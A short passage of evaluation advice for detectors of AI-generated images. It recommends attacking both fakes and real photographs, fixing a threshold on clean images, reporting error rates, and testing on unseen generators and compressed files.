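- An attack with no limit on its size still fails on some images.

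Tests of generated-image detectors should also include attacks on both generated images and photographs. The first show whether a fake can pass as real, and the second show whether someone could discredit a genuine picture. The AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one, so the tester should choose it on separate, unattacked images and then report the share of photographs wrongly flagged and the share of generated images missed. The test should also include images from generators whose autoencoders the detector doesn't have, and files that have been compressed and resized as they commonly are on websites.
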